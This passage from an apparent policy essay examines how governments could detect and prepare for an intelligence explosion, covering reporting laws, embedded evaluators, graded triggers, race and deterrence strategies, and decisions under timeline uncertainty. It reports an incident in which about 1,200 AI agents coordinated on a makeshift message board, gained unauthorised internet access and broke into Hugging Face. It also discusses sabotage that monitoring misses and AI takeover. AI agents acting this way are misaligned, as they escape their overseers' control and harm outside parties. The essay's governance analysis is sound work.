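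- **Likelihood.** How companies divide research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for automated researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate r.
- **Onset.** The share of research contributions that AI makes, and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.
- **Oversight.** Where AI takes part in major research decisions, who checks it, and what incidents have occurred.

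They concede that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky". This weakens any plan that depends on announcing that one has begun. It weakens the case for collecting the data much less, because the data would be useful under almost any definition.

Some of the data is commercially sensitive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could confidentially report their computing use, the share of their spending that goes to computing, the role of AI in major decisions and sabotage attempts, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could also hide one company accelerating much faster than the rest.

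### What the law requires

The best-known reporting law is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of AI. The summaries are due every three months, though PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that a company may follow another written schedule. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

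New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly identical provisions on internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares both laws with the European Union's rules as of January 2026. Both state laws call for a review of risk assessments before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. Both require only summaries, not the underlying test results, and provide no independent way to check the summaries. New York also makes developers register every two years, which identifies the developers but not the systems they run internally.

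The deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter, at 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in both if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are useful for accidents, but an intelligence explosion could begin without one, because a company whose research started going very well would have no incident to report.

The EU's code of practice, which AI companies can sign under the AI Act, covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Signatories must report serious incidents even if they never release the model, but they must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that a model built into a company's own working systems probably falls under the Act, though nobody has tested this. For models kept internal, they expect regulators to receive mainly a general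 description of the company's safety procedures. The code requires a new assessment after a material change in a model's capabilities, but the company judges what is material, so a company that improves a model a little every day might never decide that it has made one.

None of these rules works as an alarm for an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report. Quarterly reports may also be too slow. In the 10% example, an ideal observer who detects the acceleration has 5.6 months left on average, and up to three of those months could pass before the next report is due.

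### What embedded evaluators add

Reports also depend on the company's honesty, and a company that fears intervention has a reason to understate how much it has automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies. American nuclear regulators already keep inspectors at power plants, and bank supervisors work in a similar way.

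An evaluator inside the company can question staff, check reported figures against the underlying records, and notice a gradual change that nobody has classed as material. METR's study of Anthropic shows the value of such access, but also the limits of a voluntary arrangement, because the company redacted key evidence. A government supervisor with a legal right to the data could see such evidence even if it were withheld from the public.

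Embedded evaluators are probably most useful if they start early, because they could record the initial rate of progress now, while people still direct the research. In the detection example, knowing that rate shortens the wait from 13.9 months to 11.2.

Better access does not show how much automation is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish automation indicators without proposing values that would trigger limits, and that the 14 indicators have no clear cut-off either.

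The companies' safety policies contain thresholds, but these describe broad effects instead of measured values. As Chan, Padarath and colleagues reported in March 2026, Anthropic's threshold was AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. OpenAI's "High" level was AI equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. METR's later range for Anthropic's acceleration includes values both below and above the twofold threshold, and it uses a different baseline period. Even evaluators with unusually good access could therefore disagree about whether the company had reached its own threshold.

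### One trigger or several?

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a policy response. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. When either happens, they want governments to reconsider plans that assume a long wait for AGI.

They are wary of "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks designed to last for years, without much change in policy. Experts may disagree about what crossing a threshold means, and the right response may depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw. This is a good argument against laws that prescribe a detailed response to a test score. It is a weaker argument against a trigger for something modest, such as a meeting or an inspection, because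 an unnecessary one does little harm.

Everyone knows what a single trigger is, and officials can't keep postponing action while they wait for more evidence. But companies can manipulate a single number. If the trigger is AI doing half of the research, a company can redefine research tasks so that AI does 49%. Such a share could also pass 50% between two annual reviews, since Anthropic's own measure rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

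A single trigger also has to use the same standard of evidence for cheap and expensive responses. Let C be the cost of a response if no explosion is under way, and L the net harm it prevents if one is. If p now stands for the probability of an explosion, acting is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 100 for each of two responses. Extra reporting has a C of 1, so it is worthwhile at any probability above about 1%. A halt to automated research has a C of 50, so it is worthwhile only above about 33%.

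If the observer in the detection test accepts a 20% error rate instead of 5%, the same formula gives 19 ideas and a decision after about 8.6 months. Suppose the prior probability that an explosion would begin was 10%. An early alarm would raise it to 31%, enough to justify extra reporting but not quite a halt. An alarm from the stricter test at 11.2 months would instead raise it to 68%, enough to justify both. More than two thirds of early alarms would be false, but extra reporting would still be a sensible response because it imposes little burden.

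A graded scheme along these lines might combine the proposed indicators as follows.

| What evaluators observe | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software projects of several weeks unaided | Officials review plans that assume slow progress | Mostly staff time |
| AI does most research tasks and progress is speeding up | Monthly reports and evaluators inside the company | Compliance costs and some risk of leaks |
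| AI makes major research decisions and monitoring misses planted sabotage | No expansion of automated research until the company fixes its monitoring | Delayed research, possibly including medical benefits |

The third row requires two kinds of evidence because its response is the most expensive. It can be applied without deciding whether an intelligence explosion has begun, since a company that cannot detect sabotage in its own automated research has a serious problem at any pace of progress.

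Different policies should follow different indicators. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to what AI has been shown to do, even before a company releases it. They want support for workers to respond to actual effects on jobs and wages. Governments would still have to build the benefit and retraining systems beforehand, because that takes years.

False alarms at the top of the scale could do lasting damage. Heavy rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and may obstruct defensive uses of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. Officials who have raised one expensive false alarm may also be ignored when they raise the next. If an alarm comes late, dangerous capabilities may already be in use by the time safeguards are ready, and some of the harm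 may be irreversible.

Graded triggers reduce the conflict between these risks but do not remove it. They work best when enough time passes between steps for people to learn from one before the next. In the example, the early and strict alarms come less than three months apart, which is too little time for most legislatures to pass a law. So before the first alarm, the legislature would have to authorise the stronger response and decide who may order it and when it ends.

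## What happens when governments and companies plan around a decisive point?

A government can authorise emergency powers for an intelligence explosion and leave its other policies unchanged, or it can build its whole AI policy around the event. If one event settles everything, little seems worth doing except reaching it first, postponing it, or stopping a rival from reaching it. Since 2024, prominent groups have proposed each of these strategies. Their advice conflicts, even though they all expect very advanced AI to determine who holds power afterwards.

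### Reaching AGI first

The most direct proposal is in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

Companies would do the work under government contracts lasting several years. The secretary of defense would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for government orders, so a chip manufacturer would have to fill the programme's orders before those of its ordinary customers.

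The commission's argument is that first-mover advantage will let whichever country leads in certain technologies shift the balance of power and profit from its lead far into the century. In 2024 it judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, but that China was advancing rapidly. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for US intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead.

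Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI. He accepted that there were risks, but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. This is a reasonable answer about who should control AGI, but it doesn't address whether anyone could control it.

The programme also lacks a clear endpoint. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet just the first part of this definition.

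If AI improves gradually, a country that is three months ahead today may still be only three months ahead next year, and it may gain more from using AI widely than from owning the best model. The new data centres would still be useful, but priority orders could take chips away from the hospitals and manufacturers trying to adopt AI. Planning around the wrong date would also cause problems. If AGI is decades away, the programme's chips will be obsolete long before it arrives, and if it is a year away, companies may well build it before Congress has agreed on a budget.

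### Postponing superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends almost the opposite: an international deal, called Plan A, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported its release in July, summarised the reasoning as a belief that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and that none of them has an adequate plan for controlling it. It doesn't expect the leading company to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own. Even if that company kept control of its AI, a tiny group of people would command the world's only superintelligences for some months, and could use them to take over. The project wants the competitors to agree not to race, because even winning would be dangerous.

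In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before AI would otherwise have taken over AI research. They make all AI research public so that governments can see what companies are doing and enforce limits, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The two countries deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could wreck the other's AI computers if the deal collapsed. AI keeps advancing despite the delay, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans still have paid work.

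Plan A presents the deal as a recommendation and its consequences as predictions. Its authors wrote it as a dated story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. This is a good test, and it exposes some of Plan A's own difficulties. For example, public research could include a method for building dangerous AI on modest hardware, so the plan has to slow such discoveries as well as track large computers.

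The scenario's dates already look doubtful. In November 2026 the same group forecast that AI able to do all of a company's AI research would arrive in 2027, two years before the deal. The group chose a timeline only because a concrete story has to have one, and it wants governments to act soon because it doesn't know how much time remains. If the event comes early, the group's advice is still useful to a government that ignores the scenario's dates.

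If superintelligence would not have arrived before 2060, delaying it until 2040 would do little harm in itself. But the countries would have given up commercial secrets and prepared to destroy each other's computers for no good reason. If progress were gradual, it would also be unclear which system the deal should postpone. Public research would still help outsiders judge the risks of each new system, though companies might invest less if rivals could copy their discoveries.

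### Deterring a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that neither a race nor a voluntary halt would work. They say satellites could easily detect a Manhattan Project for AI, and China would respond before the United States finished it. They think a halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

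"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes relying on mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. If one state tries to build superintelligence, its rival is in danger if the state loses control of the system and could be dominated if the state keeps control. The rival therefore has a reason to sabotage the project either way, and a state that understands this will not make the attempt.

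Sabotage could begin with spying and then escalate:

1. Insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training of a model.
2. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
3. Missiles destroy the data centre.
4. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Defence would be difficult because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. It could still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see more of what happens inside them.

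An important weakness of the nuclear analogy is that a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack a research project before it has done any harm. The state must recognise a dangerous project in time, with less information than the ideal observer who needed 11 of the 17 months before the singularity. Spies could help by finding out how much of the research AI was doing, but the state might still bomb an ordinary commercial data centre or act too late to stop the project.

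The historical precedents are also mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They also mention Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment equipment. Stuxnet is better evidence that states will sabotage a rival's technology, but Iran's programme survived.

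Deterrence is much less effective if progress is gradual. If a rival improved its AI slightly every month, no single improvement would be an obvious reason to attack, and a threat to start a war over one would not be credible. Getting the date wrong matters less than it does for the other two plans, because a state would respond to a rival's project rather than to a predicted date. The other parts of the strategy, such as keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and manufacturing more chips at home, also depend less on a decisive point.

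### Setting a speed limit

Chan and colleagues propose something more modest. They want governments to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, but leave open whether and how governments should use them. Their options include:

- Companies could expand automated research only if they monitored it adequately, or if people outside the company also had a say.
- A rule could limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period.
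- Governments could prepare, with data centre operators, to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else.
- Companies could run some tests on computers with no connection to the internet.

The last option is a response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, and broke into Hugging Face to get private information. A physically isolated network would have made this much harder.

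A speed limit doesn't require anyone to know when an explosion will begin, because it would have no effect until progress became fast. But the speed is hard to measure. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration was so wide that nobody could have said with confidence whether the company was breaking a law that allowed at most a doubling. A monitoring requirement would be easier to enforce, and it would also be useful if progress were gradual.

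A country that slowed its own companies might hand the lead to another. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to fund ways of verifying an international agreement before they negotiate one. They also suggest running war games, sharing information about incidents, and deciding whether and how to deter other countries from expanding automated research. Several coauthors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, work for companies that these measures would restrict.

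### A decisive point in a contract

For almost seven years, the arrival of AGI was supposed to change Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology under the companies' partnership. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this arrangement through their public statements. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

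| Date | How the companies would know that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter defined AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 | OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods, and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
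| April 2026 | No test in the published terms | Payments run to 2030 and a licence to 2032, whatever happens |

The 2023 test only became public in December 2024, through a report by The Information that Willison quotes. It replaced a vague idea with a profit figure, which doesn't measure how capable a system is. A company could earn $100 billion from AI that was well below human level, and a far better system might earn little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. The test also depended on whether OpenAI's systems *could* generate the profits, so someone still had to make a forecast.

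Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October, a panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This was sensible, since OpenAI would have gained from declaring AGI and Microsoft would have lost. The companies also limited how much depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, and would lose access to confidential research methods when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

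But the panel would still have needed a definition, and experts did not agree on one. Within a few months, an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already counted as AGI. With billions of dollars at stake, the losing side would have had a strong reason to challenge the panel's decision.

In February 2026 the companies said that their definition and process had not changed, but two months later they replaced the agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with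 Amazon and Google. Willison takes the new wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer exists, which seems right, though the companies have published only a summary.

Microsoft's announcement emphasises certainty and predictability, which are good reasons to prefer a date for financial terms. But the companies gave up an arrangement that would have kept AGI out of a commercial licence. If AGI arrives in 2027, Microsoft will now have a licence to it for another five years. Governments can't solve their problem by setting a date. A payment due in 2030 is equally useful whatever AI can do by then, but a safeguard due in 2030 may be useless if dangerous AI arrives in 2028. The case is strong evidence against using "AGI" as a legal test, but much weaker evidence against preparing for particular events.

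### What the framing gets right

Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, as they did with aircraft and medicines, but some mistakes cannot be corrected afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of fully automated AI research at full scale without risking disaster. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in an AI race would, by contrast, accept a risk above 10%.

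The framing also draws attention to work that has to start early. If a safeguard takes three years to build and an explosion lasts one, the government must start at least two years before the explosion even to finish by its end. AI may also speed up threats more than it speeds up protection. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps to design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to each patient. Funding vaccine factories in advance would help in that case and in an ordinary pandemic.

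Some opportunities may be brief. Two countries are more likely to agree on limits while neither knows which will win, because each could be the loser. Once one is clearly ahead, it has less to gain from a deal. A gradualist who waits to see how AI affects society could miss the chance for an agreement.

These arguments apply whenever something irreversible could happen faster than institutions can respond, even if it isn't a singularity or a single event. Their weakness is that they can seem to justify almost any expense. A government still has to ask how likely the outcome is and what else it could do with the money.

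### Harms that come sooner

Officials who plan around a decisive point may neglect problems they already have. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, warns that people who expect AGI to solve everything will postpone difficult decisions. His example is experts who are willing to use far more energy now in the hope that AGI will provide a way to deal with climate change. If AGI never arrives, or doesn't provide one, climate change will have got worse in the meantime.

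Salvaggio, who co-wrote Blili-Hamelin's paper against making AGI the goal of research, adds that the term's vagueness helps companies sell their plans to governments. He describes an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, moved between about half a dozen definitions of AGI. They ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, a definition that Salvaggio thinks could include a calculator. A minister who funds "progress towards AGI" under such a broad definition can't tell whether the money was well spent.

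His evidence about AGI is weaker than his title suggests. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That question was about a method, not a date, and researchers have changed their methods a good deal since. A second result supports him better, since 77% would rather design AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly.

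He also doesn't identify a government programme that lost money or attention because officials were preparing for AGI, so the neglect is plausible but unproven. It also isn't inevitable, since a rule requiring companies to secure their models would protect against ordinary thieves today and a rival state later. The conflict is sharpest when a race leads officials to see present-day rules as obstacles. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that light regulation didn't concern him at that point, and that he would worry more if America were complacent while China surged ahead.

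### When the named year passes

Predicting a date gets people's attention, but it can make them trust the warning less if the date passes and nothing happens. Even a correct forecast can have this effect. Suppose an adviser correctly tells a minister that there is a 20% chance of AGI each year. There is still a 51% chance that three years will pass without it. By the fourth year, the minister may well have stopped listening, though the risk is still 20%.

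*AI 2027* had this problem before 2027 began, when newspapers treated its authors' later median forecasts as a retreat. That shows how journalists react, but there is much less evidence about officials. They would probably react the same way, particularly if they had defended an expensive programme by naming a year.

The year in *AI 2040* is different because it is a target. If superintelligence has not arrived by 2040, supporters could say that the delay succeeded, while critics could say that the danger was never real. To show that the delay succeeded, supporters would need evidence that companies could have built superintelligence earlier but held back, which is another reason for governments to keep good records of AI research.

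### Can expecting a race cause one?

Fisher and Severini make a more fundamental objection. People who believe that AGI is inevitable, and that the first to build it will gain an enormous advantage, have a strong reason to build it quickly. Their competitors then have the same reason. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They credit Vinge with noticing this pressure in 1993 and suggest adding a "competition explosion" to the usual theories of the singularity.

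The belief that the winner takes everything can strongly affect a country's decision to race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose officials value their own country's victory at 100 and a loss of control over AI at 0. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win, but there is a 20% chance that they lose control of AI. If one holds back, the other wins and can be more careful, so the risk falls to 5%.

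| Value officials place on a rival's victory | Value of racing | Value of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as losing control) | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.95 × 0 = 0 | Race |
| 80 (disappointing but tolerable) | 0.8 × 90 = 72 | 0.95 × 80 = 76 | Hold back |

The technology and its dangers are the same in both rows. Racing stops being the better choice when the value of a rival's victory passes about 73. Officials who see AI as one contest with one winner will put that value near zero and race, even though racing makes a catastrophe four times as likely. Officials who expect years of ordinary competition, in which the loser can catch up, have much less reason to race.

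A race could also undermine the stability needed to use AI well. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people need institutions that let them keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and that nobody can build these institutions without enough stability among competing powers.

One link between such beliefs and officials' proposals is well documented. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited warnings from scientists and experts when he proposed new steps towards governing AI globally. The warning led him to propose international cooperation rather than a race. Fisher and Severini complain, however, that he presented one side of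 a divided field as the view of experts in general.

The commission's influence is less certain. Its report shows that an official body accepted the first-mover argument, but its recommendation to Congress is not law, and according to Axios, commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers in February 2025. Similarly, Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, but that does not show that it changed any policy.

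The larger claim, that belief in AGI drives its development, is still conjecture. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Fisher and Severini would expect this, but companies might also invest heavily because they expect to sell a useful product. Nobody knows how much they would have invested if they had never heard of AGI.

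Predictions can also lead people to prevent what was predicted. The AI Futures Project predicted in *AI 2027* that a race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, then wrote Plan A to avoid that outcome. A warning can encourage either a race or a treaty, probably depending on whether the people who hear it think their rivals would cooperate.

Fisher and Severini suspect that probabilistic forecasts carry over assumptions from people who believe in the singularity. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organisers had run, and people who took AGI seriously were presumably more likely to reply. This criticism applies less to the survey by Grace and colleagues, which recruited researchers who had published at leading AI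 venues.

Officials who plan with probabilities can still face pressure to race. In the example, suppose they would value a rival's victory at 90 under ordinary competition and at 0 if the winner takes everything. If they think there is a 10% chance that the winner takes everything, the average is 81, and they should hold back. At 20% the average is 72, and they should race. A fairly small probability of a decisive point can therefore lead to the same policy as certainty. But officials who have written the probability down can at least see that the decision depends on it and ask how good the evidence is.

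## What should a government do if it accepts that the date is uncertain?

Most safeguards against dangerous AI take years to build, so a government has to decide when to start before it knows when it will need them. A probability distribution over dates can help with this decision without being reduced to a best guess. The decision depends on how much of the probability falls in the years when an early start would make a difference.

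### From a distribution to a decision

Suppose a government is considering an inspectorate to catch dangerous AI projects. Let F(t) be the probability that AI reaches some dangerous level within t years. The inspectorate takes L years to build, and the government can start now or in w years. If the inspectorate is ready in time, it prevents a loss D. Starting now costs an extra k.

If the AI arrives within L years, the inspectorate is too late whatever the government decides. If it arrives after L + w years, the inspectorate is ready either way. Starting now helps only if the AI arrives in between, so it is right if

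[F(L + w) − F(L)] × D > k

Ord's Forethought essay on broad timelines uses as an example Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In early 2026, Ord divided the forecast's probability among American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later terms.

An inspectorate that takes three years to build would be ready in early 2029 if the government started now, and in early 2033 if it waited four years. The next presidential term covers the same period, so F(3) is 28% and F(7) is 63%, which puts the probability that the date falls in that period at 35%. With invented values of 1,000 for D and 100 for k, starting now averts an expected loss of 350 at a cost of 100, so the government should start now.

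Officials who ask for a single date get very different advice:

| Date | Where it comes from | What it implies in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | The peak of Kokotajlo's distribution | Too late: the inspectorate would not be ready until 2029 |
| 2030 | Kokotajlo's median | Start now |
| 2038 | Ord's own median | Wait: a start in 2030 would still be early enough |

Kokotajlo's forecast had 2028 as the most likely year and 2030 as the median. An official who relied on the most likely year would abandon the project, even though Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, while one who relied on the median would begin it.

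Ord's median is misleading too. He gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 20% within five and 50% by 2038. If the probability rises evenly between the fifth and twelfth years, F(7) is about 29% and the window holds about 19%. His full distribution therefore also favours starting now, although his median alone says to wait. (His target is not quite the same as Kokotajlo's, but the difference hardly matters here.)

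Earlier dates can weaken the case for a project that takes years to finish. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts put much more probability before 2028, when a three-year project begun today would still be unfinished, which strengthens the case for safeguards that take months. In the early 2026 forecast, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a further 18% chance of arrival in the two years after that. An inspectorate built in one year instead of three would have been ready in time in that further 18% of cases.

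Google DeepMind plans its safety research partly around uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are highly uncertain about the date but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, made up mostly of measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

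### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that dangerous AI arrives as a single event, that the inspectorate is useless until it is finished and then works perfectly, that the loss is equally large in every year, and that nothing the government does changes the date. It also covers only one length of delay. If the 35% is spread evenly over the next term, each year's delay adds about 9% of D to the expected loss. A government that postpones the project by a year four times adds the full 35%, even if it never decided on a four-year delay.

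The most serious omission is what the government might learn by waiting. Dean Ball, who helped write the American government's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that regulation is path dependent, because a law keeps its authors' assumptions in force after those assumptions have turned out to be wrong. California's SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, would have written training compute thresholds into statute, and Ball says they were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill.

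Ball opposed SB 1047 because he thought AI models did not yet reason well enough to make catastrophic risks a near-term concern. He publicly promised to revise his position if that changed. OpenAI then released o1, its first reasoning model, and a year later he supported SB 53. Waiting worked well for him, partly because he had said in advance what evidence would change his mind, and partly because that evidence arrived while there was still time to legislate.

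His worry can be included in k. Suppose an early start costs 50 in money and has an even chance of locking in a bad rule that does 400 of damage. Then k is 250. Starting early is still worthwhile on Kokotajlo's figures, which give an expected benefit of 350, but not on Ord's, which give only about 190. Hiring people who understand AI might cost the same 50 and lock in very little, so it is worthwhile on both forecasts. Disagreements about dates therefore matter most for policies that are expensive or hard to undo.

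### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks nearly everyone should spread their probability over decades. Well-informed people from several fields disagree about the date, and anyone with a narrow range has to believe that almost none of the others understand the question better. Many of these people have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his 80% interval in early 2026 ran from 2027 to after 2050.

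Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's forecast to a smart policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance of falling outside even that range. Ord admits that this conclusion undersells the forecast, but he prefers it to "four years", which almost everyone would understand as three to five.

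Disagreement among experts is a good reason for an outsider to be unsure, but some of it concerns definitions, and new evidence can reduce the rest. A government that is deeply uncertain about the date should therefore still revise its forecast as evidence arrives. For example, a minister who adopted a broad distribution in early 2026 should have shifted it toward earlier dates after METR's report on Anthropic.

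Ord warns governments against two mistakes. One is to pick whichever date is convenient because the experts cannot rule it out. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty clears. Ord expects it to clear only when the events are under way, and by then the remaining options will be crude. Forethought's paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion illustrates this with twentieth-century history run at ten times its actual speed, which would have shortened the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the participants would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours.

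Ord's warning and Ball's caution conflict less than they seem to. Ball waited for evidence about a particular danger, and it came. Ord doubts that evidence will settle the date of transformative AI early enough. A government can reasonably wait for evidence about a particular danger if it prepares for that danger in the meantime.

Ord advises governments to hedge by giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for an early arrival. He thinks governments and academics do too little of this, but that people who already work on AI risk may do too much, and may in effect be betting on an early date.

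Ord also wants people to continue some projects that take years to have an effect. A book needs about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Kokotajlo's early 2026 figures, which have a median of 2030, it would keep no more than half. In both cases, if the book was worth three times as much as the best quick alternative before this discount, it would still be the better choice. For a government, similar long-term projects include foundational research and training specialists. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Hundreds of people now work in the field, and many governments want to hire them.

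If AI arrives late, the world will have changed, and policies tailored to today's companies and technology may fit it badly. By 2035, other companies may lead the industry, unemployment may have reached double digits, and China may have had thirteen years to build up its chip industry in response to American export controls. SB 1047's computing thresholds would have become a poor fit much sooner.

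### Sorting policies by how much the date matters

Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, give similar advice to American officials. They want officials to ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Defence planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is, and the RAND team thinks agencies should plan for rapid AI progress in the same way. The team considers trends in computing and investment fairly robust signals, but rates predictions of specific years and of economic effects as weak.

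A common argument for preparing early compares the harm from two mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s has only built testing laboratories and hired experts earlier than necessary, and it can still use both. Preparing too much therefore looks far less harmful than preparing too little.

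Sarma and colleagues reply that excessive preparation does harm that is easy to miss. Money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted because of a bad rule. In the decision rule, the original argument assumes that D is enormous and k is small, while the reply is that k may be much larger than it looks. Both can be right because k depends on the policy, and is small for a testing laboratory but may be large for a strict licensing system.

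They therefore sort policies by how much each depends on the date:

- **Useful at any date.** Governments need technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international talks.
- **Dependent on the date.** Strict safety requirements in the near term assume that AI will arrive early, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it will arrive late. Officials should state these assumptions and say when they will reconsider them.
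- **Continuous.** Support for research, computing infrastructure and training should carry on whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and restarting is wasteful.

For security, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, since an unnecessary testing laboratory costs much less than an unexpected weapon.

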